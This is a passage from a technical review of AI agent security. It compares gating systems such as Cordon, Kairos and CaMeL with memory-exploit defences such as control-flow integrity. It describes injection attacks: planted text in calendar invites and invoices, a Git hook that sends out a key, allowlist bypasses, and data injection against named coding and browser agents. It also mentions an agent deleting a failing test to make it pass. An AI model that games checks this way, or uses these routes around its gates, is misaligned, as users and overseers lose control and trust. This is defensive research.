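*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) starts with the example of an agent investigating an outage. The agent reads logs containing a secret key, summarises them, writes a note about the repair and prepares a Slack message for the team. Each step is reasonable by itself, and harm occurs only if the key ends up in the summary and the summary goes into the message.

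They also make a more general argument. A gate has only a partial view of what an agent has done. If a harmful history and a harmless one look identical in that view, no gate with that view can reliably tell them apart, however good its judgement. A reviewer who sees only the text of a Slack message may have no way to know that it derives from a secret. Cordon therefore widens the view to the whole task. It sits between the agent and its tools and handles a task in three phases:

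1. **Prepare.** Cordon applies the agent's file changes to a shadow copy. The agent can read its own changes there, but nothing outside the transaction can. Messages and other outside actions wait in an outbox. Cordon also records which results, changes and messages derive from which earlier results.
2. **Validate.** Cordon checks all of this together against the user's current intent, the authority the agent has received and the system's policy.
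3. **Commit or abort.** If the check succeeds, Cordon copies the file changes to the real workspace and releases the approved messages. Otherwise it discards the changes and cancels the messages.

The paper states the condition formally:

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

T is the transaction, and Cₜ is the combination of intent, authority and policy at time t. E is the set of outside effects, and W and D are the files written and deleted. In words, Cordon may commit a task only if the task is valid under the current constraints, its outside effects are still pending, and its file changes can still be undone.

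The *commit boundary* is the point at which an effect becomes permanent or visible to others, such as when a file reaches the real workspace or Cordon sends a message. Before committing, Cordon lists the staged changes in a manifest, and it copies the files only if they still match it. A sent message can't be recalled, so if the system crashes around the time of sending, Cordon won't resend it unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

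The researchers tested Cordon on 45 workflows they wrote with a built-in risk, such as a secret reaching an outgoing message or a clean-up command deleting far too many files. Without protection, the agent caused the harmful effect in all 45. Simplified versions of existing defences stopped 14 before they took effect, detected 5 afterwards and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. This supports the argument about partial views, but the researchers built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon is meant to catch, and they did not test it against attackers who adapted to it. On samples of two benchmarks of ordinary tasks, agents with Cordon did at least as well as agents without it.

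Cordon's effect on running time depended on what happened to risky actions. The average workflow took 25.6 seconds without Cordon. With Cordon, it took 31.4 seconds (23% longer), including the wait for approval, when the approver accepted everything, and 23.6 seconds when the approver rejected risky actions, because some tasks ended early. Token use fell by about a quarter in every mode, partly because some tasks ended early, so the reduction may not apply to harmless work.

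Undoing a failed step took about 4 milliseconds, and the agent could then continue correctly in all 15 trials. Restoring files with Git, the usual version-control program, left dozens of stray differences, and the agent could not continue correctly in any trial.

Cordon covers only tools whose effects it can observe. It blocks other tools or records that they have crossed the boundary. The prototype also has about 14,400 lines of handwritten code, which is a lot to verify for a system meant to act as a reference monitor.

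Kairos, a system built by Hempel and colleagues, puts the boundary around the agent's whole virtual machine, so tool calls and scripts the agent wrote both reach the boundary as file operations and network requests. Kairos releases an operation or request if the values that determine what it does, such as its recipient or command, come from trusted sources. It holds most others while the agent keeps working, and a second model later decides which to release. If the agent needs a network response before it can continue, the second model has to decide immediately.

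On AgentDojo, with simulated tools in place of the virtual machine, Kairos reduced successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks when not under attack. When the researchers refused every doubtful effect outright, attack success hardly changed, but the agent completed only 42.7% of its tasks. Much of the usefulness that strict gates lose therefore seems recoverable, but this requires trusting another model with the doubtful cases.

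In *Mnemosyne* (Chang and Geng, 2026), the gate uses fixed code rather than a model to check each proposal against a set of declared constraints and the current state of the plan. In the paper's opening example, an agent rearranges a family's Thanksgiving after a flight delay. Its plausible new schedule assumes an off-peak drive during rush hour and leaves Grandma without a lift. The gate rejects both errors. Another rule forbids a repair from removing the evidence of the problem it is meant to solve, so an agent couldn't "repair" a failing test by deleting it. The gate reduced throughput by 5.2–6.6%. In a small trial, four language models submitted 80 proposals, and the system committed none that were invalid under the declared constraints. The gate won't catch a danger that nobody wrote down, and the paper's proofs assume that no other code can write to the permanent record.

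*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) is about mistakes rather than attackers. Its system divides data analysis into cycles of exploring, executing and checking, and keeps a cycle's results only if the cycle passes the check. The check looks for errors, uses a small model to estimate how well the evidence supports the code, and has a language model reflect on the result. If the check fails, the agent tries again, and the failed attempt doesn't enter its memory or workspace. With the same underlying model, the system scored 74.6% on a data-analysis benchmark, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code, but it took more than twice as many coding steps and cost 10 cents instead of 8. With a stronger model, it scored only 3.2 points higher than Claude Code and cost 61 cents instead of 12.

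### The common form and its two assumptions

All these gates follow one rule. Let *s* be the state of the agent's world, including its files, accounts and messages already sent, and let *a* be a proposed action. A policy π says "allow" or "deny" for each combination of the two, and the runtime obeys:

apply *a* in state *s* only if π(*s*, *a*) = allow

The designs differ in what counts as *a* and in how π reaches its answer:

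| Design | What *a* is | When π allows it | What can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval | One tool call | A person, a rule or another model approves it | Every later action |
| Plan-then-execute | One tool call | It is the next step in the plan | The contents passed between steps |
| Dual-model | One tool call | The model that reads no untrusted text requested it | The values behind the names |
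| CaMeL | One tool call with labelled arguments | It is next in the program and the policies accept its labels | Which prepared branch runs, and any values the policies accept |
| Cordon | All the staged effects of a task | They pass validation together | What other programs and people do with the results |

The rule assumes that the action *a* that runs is the one the gate checked. But the action or the state may change between the check and the execution. If a user approves a command that runs a test script, and something edits the script before the command starts, the command's text is the same but its effect is different. PaX's strong rule prevents the equivalent problem in memory, because nothing can write to a page that is allowed to run. Agents need some substitute for that rule. Cordon compares the staged files with its manifest before it commits them, and each human approval covers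 one action, one destination and a limited time. Mnemosyne rejects proposals that rest on an outdated view of the state.

The rule also assumes that the effects of *a* end when *a* ends. It treats an action as a step from one state to the next and checks that step. The build setting in the failing-test example violates this assumption because it takes effect in a later build. The agent never proposed that build, so the gate has no *a* to check.

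Transactions help only if the consequences appear before the commit. In an example from Hempel and colleagues, an untrusted guide tells an agent to install a hook, a script that Git runs automatically at certain moments. Kairos holds the new file, the agent's next Git command runs the hook, and the hook tries to send out a private key. Kairos blocks the attempt and discards the file. If nothing had run the hook before the end of the task, the second model would have had to decide without that evidence. In Cordon, a file becomes available to programs outside the transaction only when it is committed.

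### What narrower agents give up

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer meaningful and reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences rely on current kinds of language model. They prefer agents built for specific jobs, on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

For some jobs the sacrifice is small. A customer-service agent can choose from a fixed list of actions and never read their results, so text in those results cannot influence it. An agent that collects invoices can send each file to a separate model that may answer only yes or no, so a malicious file can at most be mistaken for an invoice.

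Other jobs lose more when the agent is restricted. If an assistant for organising files can use only ready-made commands, it can no longer sort files by what they are about, which was the main reason to use a language model. An agent that writes database queries but can't read the results can't detect an incomplete answer and try another query. The safest coding agent the researchers consider receives outside code and documentation only as a strict list of functions, perhaps with names of at most 30 characters, without the explanations and examples a programmer would normally rely on.

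Xiang and colleagues are less willing to give up on general agents. They accept that such agents must revise their plans and that rules alone can't judge every revision. They propose letting a model make some security decisions, but showing it only a little structured information and asking it a narrow question. They would send ambiguous cases to a person, because even a perfect model couldn't tell which emails a particular user considers urgent.

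The results for Kairos suggest that a fairly general agent can be much safer and still keep most of its usefulness. They don't refute Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, whose claim is about guarantees. Hempel and colleagues guarantee only that nothing leaves the virtual machine until the monitor releases it. They can measure how often the monitor releases the right things, but they can't prove that it always will. When an attacker adapted the planted text to their system over six rounds, 8.8% of the attacks succeeded.

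## Approved pieces used in an unapproved order

Many of the gates described so far check one action at a time, so they can let through a series of actions that nobody would have approved as a whole. Memory protection has the same weakness. W^X keeps the processor from running code that arrived as data, but it doesn't restrict the order in which legitimate code runs. Attacks that exploit this are the second of PaX's three levels. Solar Designer, who made the Linux stack non-executable in 1997, pointed out the problem that same year.

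### Borrowing whole functions

Nearly every Unix program loads the standard C library, or libc, a collection of ready-made functions that includes ways to call on the operating system. In a return-to-libc attack, the attacker overwrites the address at which the program will continue so that it points to a libc function rather than to their own input, and uses the overflow to supply the function's arguments. Because libc is legitimate code, its memory pages have execute permission, so the processor runs the function.

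Solar Designer (1997), in *Non-executable stack patch*, wrote that this was probably the best way around his protection, which he called "by no means a complete solution". He still thought it useful, because the attacker had to know exactly which version of libc the target was using. If a malicious web page was built for the wrong version, the visitor's browser would crash, and the visitor might not come back. Two months later, *Getting around non-executable stack (and fix)* presented a working attack and a fix. The following year, Solar Designer said that attackers could bypass the patch, that it was still worth using, and that people should still fix the overflows they knew about.

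So the makers of W^X systems had years of warning. Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues guess in *Return-Oriented Programming* that the industry may have gone ahead because people thought W^X would at least make attacks harder. The return-to-libc attacks they had seen mostly ran a few functions one after another, without branching, which looked limited, and defenders might have hoped to weaken these attacks further by removing the most dangerous functions from libc.

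### Fragments are enough

Shacham (2007), in *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone*, showed that an attacker can use short fragments of existing code instead of whole functions. In this technique, called return-oriented programming, each fragment ends in a "return" instruction, which makes the processor take the next address from the stack and continue there. Normally that address leads back to the code that called the function. If an attacker controls the stack, it leads to the next fragment instead. The addresses on the stack then work as a program, with the fragments as its instructions.

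Roemer and colleagues found fragments in libc that could load a value, combine two values or choose between two paths. Together, these fragments could perform any computation. The result held on two very different processors, the PC's and Sun's SPARC. PC instructions vary in length, so a processor that starts in the middle of one may read a different instruction that no programmer wrote. SPARC instructions all have the same length, which prevents this, but libc still contained enough fragments. The researchers conjecture that any sufficiently large body of code would too. Removing dangerous functions therefore doesn't help much, because the fragments can come from harmless ones.

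W^X keeps data and code apart, but what a program does also depends on the order in which its code runs. That order is partly determined by return addresses, which are data the program must be able to write. Someone who controls this data can therefore choose what the program computes without adding any code.

Roemer and colleagues claim only modest practical importance for this. On most systems, an attacker needs only enough reused code to make their own code executable, and people had known how to do that since 1999. Computing entirely with fragments mattered on machines where memory permissions can't change, such as the iPhone and one model of American voting machine. These machines come closest to PaX's strong rule, so the result shows that an attacker can compute anything even under that rule. Code reuse in general became standard practice among attackers. Larsen and Sadeghi (2018),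 in *The Continuing Arms Race*, mention that even Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, used it.

Some early defences looked for suspicious use of return instructions, and researchers defeated them with a variant of the attack that used no returns. Szekeres and colleagues explain that no policy can stop the attack at its last step, because a system can't block valid code that is already in the program. It has to intervene earlier, when the program jumps to that code.

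### Fixing the paths in advance

Abadi, Budiu and colleagues (2005), in *Control-Flow Integrity*, had already proposed checking the jumps. Their method begins with a control-flow graph, a map of the program that shows its blocks of code and every jump it may make from one block to another. If *E* is the set of permitted jumps and the program runs through blocks v₁, v₂, …, vₙ, control-flow integrity requires that

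(vₖ, vₖ₊₁) ∈ *E* for every *k* from 1 to *n* − 1

Most jumps have a fixed destination, so a tool can check them before the program runs. Other jumps, including returns, go to an address that the program looks up as it runs. For these, the tool puts a label at each valid destination and adds a check before each jump that stops the program if the destination's label is wrong. In the paper's example, a sorting function can use either of two comparison functions, "less than" or "greater than". Both carry the same label, so the sorting function can jump to either one but not into the middle of an unrelated function.

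The scheme is meant to work even if an attacker can change all of the program's data at any time. It relies on three assumptions, and the paper includes the warning that "assumptions are often vulnerabilities". The labels must not appear by chance elsewhere in the code, the program must not be able to change its own code, and it must not be able to run its data as code. The last two amount to W^X, so control-flow integrity depends on W^X.

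Abadi and colleagues examined well-known attacks by hand, including the Blaster and Slammer worms, and concluded that their method would have stopped all of them except Nimda and a few like it. In those exceptions, a program misread an input such as a web address and launched a command shell. The program's graph already allowed it to launch other programs, so the attacks made no jump that the graph prohibited.

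The checks made benchmark programs 16% slower on average and 45% slower at worst. Both figures exceed the roughly 10% slowdown that Szekeres and colleagues found the industry would tolerate.

### Loose graphs and exact ones

Later versions reduced the overhead by using fewer labels, sometimes only two or three for a whole program. They also didn't need an exact graph, which is hard to recover from a compiled program without its source code. But a return could now go to almost any point in the program that follows a function call.

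In *Out Of Control* (2014), Göktaş, Athanasopoulos and colleagues tested whether loose control-flow integrity still gave enough protection. It blocks more than 98% of possible destinations, if every byte of a program's code is counted as one. The researchers modelled the strictest of three such schemes and built a working attack on Internet Explorer 8, with DEP and ASLR switched on, that used only the destinations that scheme allowed. *Stitching the Gadgets* (Davi, Lehmann and colleagues, 2014) also found loose schemes ineffective.

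The percentage of destinations a scheme removes is a poor measure of its security. *Control-Flow Bending*, by Carlini, Barresi and colleagues, gives the example of a program with 10 megabytes of code and a scheme that removes 99% of destinations. An attacker can still choose from 100,000 destinations, and an attack needs only a handful.

The same researchers then asked how good control-flow integrity could be. They imagined a perfect version in which a jump is in *E* only if some legitimate run of the program makes it. Nobody knows how to build this version, and removing any jump from *E* would break the program. They also let the attacker alter memory at only one moment. Powerful attacks were still possible in five of the six real programs they examined.

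This happens because the rule checks each jump separately. Suppose two parts of a program, A and B, both call the same function. The function should sometimes return to A and sometimes to B, so *E* includes both jumps. If A calls the function and it returns to B, the rule permits every jump, even though no legitimate run would take that path.

### Remembering who made the call

A *shadow stack* corrects this for returns. The Linux kernel documentation's *Control-flow Enforcement Technology (CET) Shadow Stack* describes it as a second stack that applications can't modify directly. When a program calls a function, the processor puts the return address on both stacks, and when the function returns, it compares the two copies. If they differ, the processor raises a fault. According to Microsoft, Windows then ends the program. In the example above, the function could return only to A.

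Adding a shadow stack stopped the attacker from running arbitrary code in three of the six programs that Carlini and colleagues studied. A shadow stack protects only function returns, so other jumps whose destinations are looked up while the program runs, such as a sorting function's jump to a comparison function, still need their own checks.

Abadi and colleagues had included a software shadow stack in 2005, but a dependable one was hard to make. Microsoft developed a software protection for returns, then abandoned it because of what its own testers found, according to a Black Hat talk by McGarr (2025). Intel and AMD now build shadow stacks into processors, and Windows has supported them for ordinary programs since Windows 10 version 1903. Microsoft leaves the ones that protect the Windows kernel off by default, though. Linux added support for shadow stacks in version 6.6, but the GNU C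 library, which most Linux programs use, initially left them off too, according to Phoronix's *Glibc Updated For Recent Linux CET Shadow Stack Support*.

### When the assumptions change

Shadow stacks combined with precise labels are among the strongest protections in use against code reuse. In *On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations*, Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert (2026) examine how well such protections work when conditions change. They call a defence *fragile* if it is likely to fail when an assumption about its deployment, its attackers or the other defences around it no longer holds.

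The researchers drew a graph of attacks instead of a graph of a program. Each point is something an attacker can do, such as read an address or change data, and each arrow is a step from one ability to another. A defence removes some arrows, and software then searches for any remaining route to one of the attacker's goals. The researchers did this for 40 defences.

One test removed W^X because graphics processors (GPUs) currently lack it. Every defence based on protecting jumps, including control-flow integrity, became fragile. Attackers who can overwrite code don't need to divert a jump, so the checks on jumps never detect anything. Defences that prevent the original memory error were unaffected.

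Another test combined two defences that are effective separately. Rust is a programming language whose safe form rules out memory errors, and companies are gradually rewriting older C programs in it. In the model, safe Rust stops attackers from diverting a program, and so does C code protected by precise labels and a shadow stack. But a program that contains both kinds of code is open to attack. The C defences allow an address to be corrupted because the C code checks it before use. The Rust code has no such check because safe Rust can't corrupt addresses itself. An attacker can therefore corrupt an address in the C part that the Rust part later uses unchecked. The researchers found 55 minimal combinations of defences that fully protect the C part by itself, and only four that remained secure alongside Rust.

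The model covers designs rather than their implementation. It treats each check as exact, so it would not reveal the problem with loose labels. Its negative results are therefore more informative than its positive ones.

Separately defended agents can fail in the same way when they are connected. When Peters-Gill and colleagues connected agents that each had their own CaMeL defence, an instruction that one agent had correctly treated as data reached another as a trusted request.

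### Commands approved by name

An allowlist that checks only command names has the same gap as W^X. It checks that each command is approved but ignores the command's arguments and place in the sequence. If a developer's machine has 2,000 commands and the allowlist includes 20, it blocks 99% of them. That figure is no more reassuring than the 98% for loose control-flow integrity, because the danger depends on what the other 20 can do. Those 20 can also form 3.2 million sequences of five commands, before counting any arguments. An agent may have good reasons to read a private file and to contact a server, but if it can do both, it can send the file to a stranger.

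Reusing approved pieces is easier in an agent than in a program's memory. To attack a program this way, someone needs a bug that gives them control of its jumps, and then has to find useful fragments in code written for other purposes. An agent's commands are documented and designed to work together, and the agent normally chooses its next command based on what it has just read. An attacker who gets text into the prompt can therefore describe a goal in plain language and leave the model to work out the sequence. A model can also assemble a harmful sequence by mistake.

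In the Claude Code case from *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, an approved network command sent secret keys off the developer's machine. The paper identifies two faults: the agent could use shell commands with unrestricted arguments at any point, whether or not its task needed them, and nothing controlled where the secret data went. Uncontrolled information flow contributed to all eleven attacks the paper analyses, and excessive privilege to six.

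Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, tells users not to rely on its allowlist for security. Its documentation calls the list "best-effort" and warns that bypasses are possible, according to Docker (2026). Docker sells sandboxes as an alternative, so it has an interest in repeating this, but Cursor has no obvious reason to understate its own product's security. The security firm Pillar Security, whose researchers had found a way past Cursor's list, argued that the industry should give up allowlists and let agents run any command inside an isolated environment.

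That seems too strong if the list is only there for convenience. As Docker says, nobody wants to approve directory listings over and over, and sparing people this may help them read the remaining requests properly. But it is a mistake to rely on the list to keep secrets from leaking.

A gate could check arguments as well as names, for example by allowing network commands to contact only certain servers. This is like replacing loose labels with exact ones, and it would stop many attacks. But the results on perfect control-flow integrity suggest that a gate that checks each command separately can still allow a harmful sequence of acceptable commands. The gate also needs some record of what came before, like the one a shadow stack keeps. An agent's gate could use a provenance label showing that a message contains text from a private file, or it could check the whole task, as Cordon does.

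### Is a fixed plan control-flow integrity?

Del Rosario and colleagues argue that plan-then-execute gives an agent "a strong form of control-flow integrity", because the agent settles its steps before it reads anything untrusted. For a plan without branches or loops, this is fair and even understates the protection. Such a plan is a single path, and the runtime tracks its place on that path, so it rejects a step that comes at the wrong time, even if the same step appears elsewhere in the plan. Control-flow integrity without a shadow stack can't check the order of returns in this way.

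The comparison also shows what a plan depends on, since each of the conditions for control-flow integrity has a counterpart in agents:

| Control-flow integrity needs | A fixed plan needs | What breaks it in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Paths fixed in advance | A plan written before the agent reads untrusted text | Replanning on the basis of tool results |
| A check on every looked-up jump | A runtime that carries out only the next planned step | An executor that chooses its own actions within a step |
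| Code that the program can't change | Tools that the agent can't change | A tool that runs files from the workspace |
| Data that the program can't run | Tools that don't treat their input as instructions | A shell or a code interpreter |

Replanning is hard to avoid, and Del Rosario and colleagues recommend it for recovering from errors. When a step fails, the planner considers what went wrong and writes new steps. If it reads the failed tool's output to do this, untrusted text can influence the new plan. Abadi and colleagues had a similar difficulty with programs that load or generate code as they run, but they could point out that most software does little of this.

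*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares the new instructions an agent picks up during a task with the scripts a web page loads. Browsers let a site's owner list where scripts may come from, and can confine embedded content to a restricted frame. Agents have no good equivalent of either. An instruction's origin is hard to establish, and attempts to limit its influence on a model only sometimes work.

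A shell or code interpreter weakens the guarantee more because it can defeat the plan without changing it. The plan fixes the tools, but some of their inputs come from data that the agent reads along the way. A bad input to a calculator produces a wrong number, but the input to a shell is itself a program, so a single shell step can carry out any series of actions that the sandbox permits. The step still matches the plan when the runtime checks it, because the right tool runs at the right point.

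Del Rosario and colleagues recommend limiting the executor to the tools for its current step. This works if the tool is a calculator, but if it is a Python interpreter with network access, the agent can send an email during a calculation step. The researchers also list sandboxed code execution among the extra protections a plan requires, and for such a step the sandbox is the main protection left.

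An attacker can change what a step in an agent's plan does without adding a step, much as an attacker can get past control-flow integrity on a GPU by changing the code without diverting a jump. In both cases the check works as designed but has nothing to detect. A developer could introduce this weakness by adding a single tool to an agent whose plans were previously quite safe.

An interpreter has this effect only when no gate checks its individual actions. CaMeL's plans are Python programs, but a policy checks every tool call they make. An ordinary shell has no such check, and coding agents can do little without a shell or something like it. A plan to repair the failing test has to include running the tests, and the tests are files in a folder that the agent can write to.

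## Approved actions carried out on altered data

A shell is risky in a fixed plan because its input is a program. But a plan can also go wrong when every tool treats its input purely as data, because the right action on a false value can do as much harm as the wrong action. The equivalent in memory protection is the third of PaX's three levels, in which a program runs its own code in the original order on data an attacker has changed. PaX's developers left most of the work on this level for later.

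### One wrong value

One SSH server, a program that lets people log in to a computer remotely, stored in memory whether the current user had passed a login check, with zero meaning no and any other value meaning yes. In *Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats* (2005), Chen, Xu and colleagues used a memory error to change that value. The server then found the attacker's password wrong but still opened a session with full control of the machine, because the value was no longer zero. They disabled a checksum test on incoming packets for the demonstration, though a published attack had already shown how to pass it.

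Neither W^X nor control-flow integrity blocks this attack. The attacker adds no code, and the server takes the same path from the login check to the session as it does when an honest user logs in.

The researchers identified four kinds of data worth attacking: settings, users' identities, input that a program has already checked, and values that record a decision, like the one in the SSH server. They also built attacks on FTP, Telnet and web servers, and each gave the attacker as much power as using the same bug to divert the program would have.

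Attackers at the time mostly diverted a program's execution instead of altering its data. The researchers suspected that this was easier because it takes little knowledge of the program, whereas a data attack requires the attacker to know what each value means. They failed to build a data attack for Sendmail, a mail server they knew less well. The value must also be in memory and still in use when the bug occurs. The attack on the SSH server would have failed if the server had reset its value to zero after reading each packet, an easy repair that protects only one value in one program.

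Attackers were predicted to turn to attacking data once defences made it hard to divert programs. Cheng, Ahmed and colleagues write in *Exploitation Techniques for Data-Oriented Attacks with Existing and Potential Defense Approaches* that many have since done so. The works they cite for this are research papers, so they are stronger evidence that researchers have turned to these attacks than that criminals have.

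### Computing with data alone

Hu, Shinde and colleagues showed in *Data-Oriented Programming* (2016) that an attack changing one value can extend to arbitrary computation.

Many servers handle requests in a loop, which may include an instruction that adds the size of a message to a running total. If a memory error lets an attacker change where the program looks for those two numbers, the attacker can make the same instruction add any number in memory to any other. Other instructions in the loop copy or compare values. An attacker who can also keep the loop running can pick one operation in each round, so that the requests together work as a program.

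This resembles return-oriented programming, but each operation lies on a path the program may legitimately take, so even an exact control-flow graph would include that path.

The researchers examined nine programs and found that eight contained the operations needed for arbitrary computation. In two of these, they confirmed that an attacker could chain the operations together. They built three complete attacks, all of which worked with DEP and ASLR on. One followed a chain of eight addresses inside a server's memory to find its private key, without needing to leak any address first. Another changed the permissions on memory pages so that the attacker could overwrite the program's code, which led from level 3 back to level 1.

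The known defences make programs much slower. Preventing the memory errors slowed programs by 116% on average in the version that Hu and colleagues cite. With *data-flow integrity*, a tool works out in advance which instructions may write each value, and the program checks before each read that the last write came from one of them. This slowed programs by between 44% and 103%, depending on how thorough the checking was, which is still far more than industry tolerates. In *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses*, Chong (2025) still describes the threat as inadequately addressed.

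W^X checks whether a program may run a piece of code, and control-flow integrity checks whether it may jump to a particular place. Data-flow integrity checks where a value came from, and there is good reason for an agent's gate to check this too.

### The schedule for the boss

In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an assistant emails today's schedule to the user's boss. Its plan is fixed, so text in the calendar can't add a recipient, but that text can still change the email's contents.

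Suppose the user has a client meeting at 10:00, and an outsider has sent an invitation for 15:00 with text planted in its description. If that text causes the model that formats the entries to list the client meeting at 11:00, the agent still reads the right calendar and emails the right person, the user's boss, but the email gives the wrong time and the boss arrives an hour late.

The tools, their order and the recipient all match the plan. The SSH server had the same problem, but here the attacker doesn't need a bug to reach the data, because people are supposed to be able to send each other invitations.

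It is hard to say what a gate should check here. A rule against outside text in the email would block the attack, but also every legitimate schedule that includes a meeting someone else arranged. If ordinary code, rather than a model, copied the times and titles, the client meeting would stay at 10:00. But the user would lose any summarising or rewording, and a made-up meeting would still appear on the list.

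*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a general rule that the user and the system's operators must authorise what an action does and whom it affects, while outside material may supply the details. For example, suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B, but the invoice contains a line asking for the money to go to account C. The agent may take the amount from the invoice, but it must take the account from the user.

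The system learns to apply this distinction from examples instead of following a fixed rule. No defence it was compared with did better on both security and usefulness. But because the gate is learned, it is as hard to verify as any other model used as a gate.

### Untrusted data taken for trusted data

The invoice rule works only if the agent can tell where each value came from. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this.

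The data an agent reads can be divided into trusted and untrusted data. Trusted data come from the tool itself, such as the sender of an email, the author of a comment or the record of which tools the agent has already used. Untrusted data are whatever an outsider can write, such as the email's text. In *agent data injection*, the model mistakes some of the untrusted data for trusted data. It receives no new instruction and continues with the user's task, but with a false understanding of the facts.

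The researchers demonstrated this on six products. Three were agents that operate web pages: Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. Each could click a different button from the one it had chosen, such as "Buy Now" instead of a link to more reviews. The other three were the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. They could run a stranger's command after mistaking it for one a project's maintainer had recommended, or accept a code change after mistaking it for one they had already reviewed.

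The coding agents asked for the user's approval first, but the explanation they showed was based on the same mistake. The attack on web agents failed against OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which gives page elements random names that an outsider can't predict. The researchers reported the problems to all the makers before publishing. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged them, but Nanobrowser had not replied.

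A first test, with no agent involved, measured how often this happens by asking six models questions about records such as emails and comments. The models gave the attacker's answer in 31% to 43% of cases with these records, and in 33% to 100% with web pages.

They then added 108 data injections to AgentDojo and ran them on an agent using GPT-5.2. Of the benchmark's 935 ordinary instruction injections, only 0.2% succeeded without any added defence, and no more than 0.7% with any of the defences. The data injections did far better:

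| Defence | Successful data injections |
|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% |
| A classifier that scans incoming text | 50.0% |
| A model that checks whether actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| Plan-then-execute | 40.7% |
| Random names for data fields | 28.7% |
| Dual-model design (CaMeL without policies) | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with its normal policies | 23.1% |
| Rules on tools and their arguments | 22.2% |
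| CaMeL in its strict mode | 0.0% |

The classifier caught about a third of the instruction injections and none of the data injections, because it looks for text that resembles a command. The model that checks actions against the user's request also did poorly, because the actions did fit the request. It referred 14 of the 108 attacks to a person, but only one of them for the right reason.

CaMeL's normal mode would probably have done better without a bug that the researchers found and reported. Its code dropped the provenance label when the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool's result, so the policies treated that value as safe. The strict mode stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without a defence.

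All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may resist these attacks better. The gap between the two kinds of attack is the more lasting finding. Developers had trained these models to ignore instructions in data. The training worked well on this benchmark but did little to help the models detect false data.

Choi and colleagues suggest several repairs. Random names add little overhead, and the agent still completed 83.3% of its tasks with them. They don't help when the agent processes a whole list, such as when it adds up payments and one entry is false. Removing suspicious characters from untrusted text also works, but it damages web addresses and file paths that the agent needs. Developers could train models to distinguish trusted from untrusted data, as they now train them to distinguish instructions from data. For stricter protection, Choi and colleagues suggest tracking where each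 value goes.

### Labels and rules

*Information-flow control* labels each value, carries the label along as the value moves through a system, and checks the label before the system uses the value. The method comes from the 1970s, and CaMeL applies a version of it to agents.

The labels cover two properties, as *SPA* (2026) explains. *Confidentiality* is about who may learn a value. *Integrity* is about how far to trust it. When a system combines two values *x* and *y* into a new value *z*, the result takes the stricter label on both counts:

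- readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)
- *z* is trusted only if *x* and *y* are both trusted

If Ana and Ben are allowed to read one document, and Ben and Carla another, only Ben is allowed to read a summary of both documents. If a stranger wrote either document, the summary is untrusted.

Rules then determine where labelled values may go. A typical confidentiality rule, given in *Flowsh* (2026), lets data leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it. An integrity rule prevents untrusted values from influencing actions that require trusted ones, such as choosing the account for a payment. A system can require an action to satisfy both rules or only one of them. If either is enough, a user can deliberately send a private file to somebody new, provided that no outside text could have influenced the decision.

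In the calendar example, the boss's address comes from the user and is trusted. The body of the email is untrusted because it includes text from an invitation. If the user and the boss are allowed to read the body, the email satisfies the confidentiality rule. It also satisfies the integrity rule, as long as that rule applies to the recipient and not to the body. If planted text replaced the boss's address with a stranger's, the email would break both rules.

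The wrong meeting time gets through. The label correctly records that the body contains outside text, but an accurate schedule would have the same label. Labels can keep an outsider from deciding where information goes or who gets paid, but they don't show whether a statement is true. When a task needs outside information, somebody still has to decide how much to rely on it.

### What the labels cost

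A label normally only gets stricter. In Fides, for example, the planner's context carries the combined label of everything in it, and the system checks every later tool call against that label. Once an untrusted email enters the context, all the planner's later decisions count as untrusted, even those unrelated to the email. As this *label creep* continues, the rules block more and more harmless work.

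Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated several agents working together and measured the share of tool calls that carried a sensitive-data label. The simulation used no language models. Each task was a set of tool calls that depended on one another's results, and any agent that received sensitive data kept the label from then on.

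When 4 of a task's 20 calls introduced sensitive data, a group of five agents that communicated through a central one had about 5 percentage points more labelled calls than a group with direct links. Agents in the middle picked up labels from data they only passed along. Splitting the work among more agents reduced the spread of labels, but the number of links to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also helped.

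None of these arrangements prevented the problem. The simulation is pessimistic in one respect, because it counts every labelled call as a loss, while a real system would allow many of them. It also has no way to remove a label, and the researchers conclude that real systems will need one. Deliberately relaxing a label is usually called *declassification*. It needs its own rules, because an attacker who can trigger it can bypass the labels.

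*Trident* (2026) tries to avoid label creep by checking each argument separately. Untrusted values stay sealed, and the planner handles them without reading them, as in the dual-model design. The planner can get short answers about a sealed value from a limited set of possibilities, and each answer uses part of a fixed budget. This budget limits how much outside data can influence the planner's decisions, so they don't become untrusted. For example, a payment may use an untrusted amount from an invoice if the amount is below a cap, but the recipient must be trusted. The invoice might still be wrong, but the cap limits the loss.

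### An agent that never obeys

All these rules require someone to write down what may go where. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proposes a standard that takes its policy from the task itself.

The classical standard is *noninterference*, which requires that nothing an attacker sees depends on the user's secrets. Many useful agents violate it by design. Suppose Alice has an assistant that sends her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker can request a meeting and see her calendar, so the assistant violates noninterference even if nobody has injected anything.

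*Relative security* compares the agent with a *reference agent*. The reference agent follows the same plan under the same gate, but its model never obeys untrusted text. A leak is a pair of possible secrets, σ₁ and σ₂, that an attacker can tell apart by sending some input and watching what comes back. If O is the real agent and V is the reference agent, O is relatively secure if, for every pair of secrets,

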